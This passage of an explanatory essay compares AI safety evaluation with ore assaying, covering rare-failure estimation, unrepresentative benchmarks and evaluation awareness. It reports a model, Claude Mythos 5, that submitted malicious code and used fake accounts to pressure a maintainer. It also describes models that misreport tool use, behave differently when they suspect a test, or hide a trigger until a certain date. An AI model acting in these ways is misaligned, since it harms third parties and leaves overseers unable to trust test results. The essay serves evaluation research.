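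Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling. Both methods worked well on short pieces of code with only one way to fail. Longer functions, which could fail in several ways, were harder. The table shows five of the twelve results for the longer functions. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count exactly, and "coverage" is the share of the original model's failures that also appeared among those from the blended model.

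| Failure rate by direct count | Straight-line estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 2.9% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 99% |

With low coverage, reweighting was off by a factor of 11 to 77, while the line was close in two cases and too low by a factor of eight in the third. With high coverage, reweighting was more accurate. The evidence comes from one model and a few coding tasks, and the direct counts for the rarest failures are uncertain (the second row is based on five failures). An evaluator also can't know the coverage in advance, because measuring it requires the direct count that these methods are meant to avoid.

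### Failures missing from the concentrate

Reweighting can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers of type X once in a million runs and of type Y nine times in a million, so its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The less safe version gives type X half the time but type Y only once in 10,000 runs. About nine out of ten batches of 1,000 runs will contain no type Y answers, and the estimate will be about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. The remaining batches usually contain a single type Y answer, whose large weight raises the estimate to about nine times the true rate. The average over many batches is correct, but an evaluator normally has only one, and if it contains no type Y answers, the roughly 500 consistent type X results make the estimate look precise. A straight line fitted to blends in which type X dominates could also miss type Y.

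Gold can escape a concentrate in the same way, for example when fine grains pass through the sieve. The assayer checks for this by analysing the remaining material. An evaluator can run the original model and look for other kinds of failure, but this check is much weaker. If the evaluator finds none in 10,000 runs, the upper limit on their rate by the rule of three is still 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate of one in a million.

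Another drawback of deliberately making failures common is that severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out. This matters most for agents that can act outside the test.

The hardest failures to estimate are those that no tester can trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in the documents it reads, but a capable model might notice other details that did not fit and so behave well in every test. Testers would then have no upward trend among the worst prompts to extrapolate, and no failures to reweight with importance sampling. A less safe version of the model would help only if it showed the same behaviour without the trigger.

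Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate probabilities without finding any failures. They recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, split each set of values into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 inputs into over four billion artificial combinations. Their estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the failure. It is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work Wu and Hilton did there, explains why such methods could still be needed. For some functions used in cryptography, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to calculate how often that output should occur by treating the outputs as random.

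In the original experiments, recombining internal values was less accurate than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the two methods more evenly matched on similar small models. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest outputs and so estimated zero, whereas recombining internal values tended to overestimate. An evaluator may prefer an overestimate when the failure would be catastrophic.

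## Comparisons of tests with use: prompts that do not represent the inputs a model meets

Standard errors and forecasts of rare failures apply to a model in use only if the test prompts resemble the inputs it will meet. If they don't, the result is biased, however many prompts the test has. Gy's theory of ore sampling treats the same problem separately from random sampling error.

### Equal chances of selection

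Gy called sampling correct if every fragment in the lot has the same chance of entering the sample. For fragments of equal mass, let q be a fragment's chance of selection and a its gold content. On average, the grade of a sample then differs from the true grade by approximately

Cov(q, a) / q̄

where q̄ is the average chance of selection. Cov(q, a), the covariance, is positive if richer fragments are more likely to enter the sample. If all the chances are equal, the covariance is zero and there is no bias. Taking twice as much material in the same way doubles both the covariance and q̄, so the bias stays the same.

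*A Primer for Sampling Solids, Liquids, and Gases* sets out Gy's list of errors, two of which make the chances of selection unequal. A delimitation error occurs when the sampler marks out the wrong material, for example by cutting a channel that narrows wherever the rock is hard. An extraction error occurs when the sampler marks out the right material but fails to recover all of it, for example because the dust blows away.

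Such errors were large at the Beatons Creek gold project in Western Australia. The gold there lies in conglomerate, a rock made of pebbles in a finer matrix, and some gold particles are 8 mm across. Geologists cut channels in trenches and collected 40 to 65 kg of rock from each. *Evaluation of Coarse Gold-Bearing Conglomerate Mineralisation at Beatons Creek, Pilbara, Western Australia* reports that these samples were badly biased because they contained too much of the gold-rich matrix, which presumably breaks away more easily than the pebbles. Drill samples from the same years weighed about 15 kg. Duplicate pairs gave a precision of ±65% for the channels and ±62% for the drilling, and neither figure includes bias.

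If 30% of such a rock is matrix at 5 grams per tonne and the pebbles contain no gold, the true grade is 1.5 grams per tonne. A channel sample with 40% matrix would give 2.0 grams per tonne. If single channel samples had a relative standard deviation of 65%, the average of 100 such samples would have a 95% interval of about 1.75 to 2.25, which excludes the true grade.

Drilling at Beatons Creek can produce the opposite error. The drill brings up chips of rock, which geologists collect as one sample per half metre drilled, and a gold-bearing layer may be thinner than that. If a layer 0.2 m thick has a grade of 1.5 grams per tonne and the rock around it contains no gold, the half-metre sample averages 0.6 grams per tonne. Mining there breaks even at 0.8 grams per tonne, so a company that could have mined the layer separately would wrongly class it as waste.

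### Prompts that nobody drew at random

A benchmark meets Gy's condition only if its designers define the inputs of interest and give each the same chance of selection. Few safety benchmarks are built this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the usual tests as a mixture of handwritten prompts, computer-generated prompts and real messages that evaluators chose because they were difficult, severe or adversarial.

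NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations names "hypothetical sampling of test items" as one source of variation in scores. The phrase appears in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University. "Hypothetical" is accurate because, even when an evaluator treats the prompts as a sample from a population rather than a fixed list, the population consists at best of other prompts that the same people might have written. The standard error shows how much the score would vary between such lists of prompts, but it leaves out the difference between all of those lists and the messages users send.

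The mix of prompts alone can change the result. AILuminate's designers chose an even split between outright requests and requests with a pretext. If a model failed on 0.1% of the outright requests and 0.9% of those with a pretext, its failure rate on the benchmark would be 0.5%. If only one in ten dangerous requests from real users came with a pretext, its failure rate on real users' dangerous requests would be 0.18%. If one message in a thousand were a dangerous request, the model would fail about twice in a million messages.

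An evaluator who knew these proportions could correct the score by weighting each kind of prompt, as in importance sampling. Weighting would not correct for any difference between invented and real pretexts. Nobody knows how likely a professional prompt writer is to produce a particular message, so the exact weights cannot be calculated.

A bias of this size can outweigh the precision gained from any number of prompts. If a benchmark gives a failure rate of 5% and the rate in use is 1%, the error is 4 percentage points. An estimate from a random sample of six real messages has about the same standard error, √(0.01 × 0.99/6).

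### Worst-case tests

Many evaluators would reply that they don't intend their tests to be representative. Attackers don't send typical messages, so testing whether a safeguard will hold requires looking for the prompts most likely to break it. Williams and colleagues also regard such tests as crucial for dangers too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary use. NIST's draft also notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst case.

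This reply is sound for some claims. If one prompt makes a model give working instructions for a weapon, the model can give them, however the tester found the prompt. Similarly, a prospector can prove that a hill contains gold with a single nugget, but cannot estimate the hill's grade from it.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the tester may have missed a prompt that a more skilled attacker would find. *When can we trust model evaluations?* separates tests of capability, which measure what a model could do if it tried, from tests of alignment, which examine when it would try. Testers can strengthen a negative result in a capability test by first training the model on examples of the task. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This training does not help in a test of alignment, because it changes the tendencies the tester wants to measure.

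| How testers choose the prompts | Claim the results can support | Claim they cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| At random from real use | How often the model fails in similar use | That failures too rare for the sample do not occur |
| Written to cover a list of hazards | How models compare on prompts of this kind | How often a model fails in use |
| By searching for failures | That a failure is possible, or that this search did not find one | How often a model fails, or that no failure exists |

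The first and third kinds of test complement each other. The second kind is the most common. It is also the easiest to misread, because its result is a percentage that looks like a failure rate in use.

### Published prompts

Even a prompt that resembles real use can become unrepresentative once it is public, because developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models broke the rules significantly more often on the exact wording of a widely circulated safety prompt, and on versions with the same meaning and about the same length. One would expect training on a public prompt to have the opposite effect and make models look safer than they are.

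Henselmans and Libert suggest that the models had learned the general rule but also a separate response to the familiar wording. They infer this from the models' answers, and their finding concerns only one published prompt. Still, the finding means that an evaluator cannot assume whether publishing a prompt will raise or lower a score. Henselmans and Libert recommend testing with groups of unpublished prompts, as MLCommons does for AILuminate's official grades.

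### What a model says it would do

Some tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to how the same model acts as an agent. In their example, a questionnaire states that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent would see one email about an upgrade among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office chat. It would have the tools to copy itself, but it would have to notice that the email matters and think of doing so without being prompted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is open.

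An incident in July 2026 provided more direct evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, but the models also had access to the real internet. In ten of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to harm.

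In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack, using another model to simulate the internet. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it carry on with the task.

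With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. A questionnaire with the same facts would therefore have rated the model safe in a situation where it always attacked.

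Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 original runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. That rate is for one challenge, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated scenarios, and several other models attacked in some of them too.

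### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by taking their prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method called deployment simulation. They draw users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. A judge model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, the same judge scores the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates of misbehaviour.

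The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although these forecasts included a software change made after the release. They made those for earlier models in retrospect.

They also tested forecasts from a conventional benchmark, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which consists of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. A score on such a test is far higher than the failure rate in use, so they converted scores into failure rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of both for earlier models.

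When a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations also gave the closer estimate of the rate in six of the nine categories that both methods covered. The number of cases is small, but the results suggest that a test made up of known failures is a poor guide to whether a new model will fail more or less often in use.

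A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, would have been closer to the real rate than the replayed conversations were in 9 of the 20 categories. On average, the replayed conversations were no more accurate than this forecast. Many rates had barely changed between the two models. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replayed conversations were closer in 8.

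The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This made the prompts fully representative, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and the real service. They caused most of the large errors and, with prompts taken from real use, mattered more than which prompts the researchers had drawn. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

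Gy's two errors also have counterparts in this method. The sample marks out only part of the models' use, because it covers ChatGPT but not the company's programming tools or business customers. Within ChatGPT, the researchers could not process conversations with attached files, and they left out users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. If models fail more often in conversations with attached files, the forecasts will be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

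The same judge scored both the replayed and the real answers, so close agreement between the two rates does not show whether the judge was accurate. Duplicate assays can also agree closely when they share a bias.

The population can change while someone is measuring it, unlike an ore body. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more within the lifetime of one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI had also adjusted its instructions to the models during that time. Even a replay of a million conversations will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

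### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has access to its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Five OpenAI models each wrote new answers to about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the failure rates with those in real use.

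For the three most recent models, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The failure rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but too rough to show whether a new model is slightly safer than the last. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent conversations.

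The average combines categories with very different errors. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

An unrepresentative test may still rank models correctly. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misbehaviour in answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. For the 11 models in both sets, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. One possible explanation is that everyday failures indicate how a model behaves when more is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll also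 consider a less reassuring one, that Petri's overall scores mainly reflect common, minor failures. The rankings are consistent with both explanations.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can infer from a prompt that it is being tested and answer differently, whereas sampling a fragment of rock does not change how much gold it contains. Williams and colleagues measured three signs that GPT-5.2 recognized tests. The conventional tests in the table look for scheming (covertly pursuing the model's own aims) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

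| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning considers how the answer will be overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

For the first row, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The other rows come from the reasoning the model wrote before answering. On all three measures, replayed conversations were close to real ones.

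Replaying an agent's work is harder, because someone has to simulate the files and services it uses. When OpenAI's simulator had access to the original code and records of past tool use, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. A more capable model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

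Newer models mention the possibility of a test far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure does not show how much the model's behaviour changed. Let r be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, p_s its failure rate in those cases and p_u its failure rate in the others. The test measures

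r × p_s + (1 − r) × p_u

Suppose r is 96% and p_u is 5%. If suspicion makes no difference, p_s is also 5% and the test gives the correct failure rate. If suspicion prevents every failure, the test gives 0.2%, which is 25 times too low for a model that suspects nothing in ordinary use. A model may also mention that it might be in a test without believing it, or recognise a test without writing anything about it.

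Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it does not fails to establish whether suspicion changes the failure rate, because suspicion is probably more common in contrived scenarios, where the failure rate may differ anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

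To isolate the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested, an experiment has to change the suspicion and keep the prompts the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested. The suppression may have had other effects, so reduced recognition may not explain the whole increase. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), measurements of test recognition based on internal activity may reflect the format of a prompt instead. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model spoke of being tested so often.

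Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model may hold back if it suspects a test of its alignment, but it may go further than it otherwise would if it thinks it is in a harmless cybersecurity exercise. In the July incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the people it was attacking as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons were often invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation but was mistakenly connected to the real internet.

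This complicates comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the recreated scenario, but its reasoning mentioned alignment tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of tests was responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the recreated scenario because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

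They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is much weaker evidence. *When can we trust model evaluations?* describes an extreme case in which a model assumes it is being tested until it sees something testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a certain very large number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not find them. No behavioural test would then show how the model acts when it believes a situation is real.

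### Salting

The nearest equivalent in mining is salting, which means secretly adding gold to samples to make a deposit look richer. The laboratory's standards and blanks give the right results, and the assay correctly measures gold that was never in the rock. If someone salts every bag the same way, the duplicates can agree too. Bre-X Minerals, a Canadian company, collapsed in 1997 after independent drilling at its Busang site in Indonesia found almost no gold where salted samples had indicated an enormous deposit.

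Salting changes the sample but not the deposit, so an independent geologist can expose the salting by drilling a new hole and guarding the core on its way to the laboratory. New prompts are not an equivalent check on a model that recognises tests, because prompts written in the same way will contain the same clues. Evaluators have to use real conversations, or replays that the model cannot distinguish from them. Salting also requires intent to deceive, whereas a model might behave better in tests just because its training included many situations that looked like tests.
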